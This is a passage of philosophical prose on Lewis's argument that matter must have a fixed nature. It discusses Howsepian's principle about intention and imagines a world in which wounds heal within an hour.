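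Predictable rules also make Lewis's claim about the will harder to answer. People would soon learn that skulls can't break, and by Howsepian's principle a rational person could then no longer intend to break one. If God intervened only occasionally and unpredictably, an attacker could still hope to succeed, but nobody could rely on the timber. More predictable protection therefore better preserves a common world, but it also more surely removes the intention to do that particular harm.

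A milder rule might avoid most of this. If every wound healed completely within an hour, a surgeon could still operate, and wood would still be hard. A man could still choose to hit his neighbour and cause her pain, though he couldn't maim her. Lewis's argument shows that matter must have some fixed nature, but not that it must have its present one, in which a blow that takes a second can disable someone for life. Lewis could reply that nobody knows what else would have to change if bodies healed so quickly, or whether people could live in such a world.
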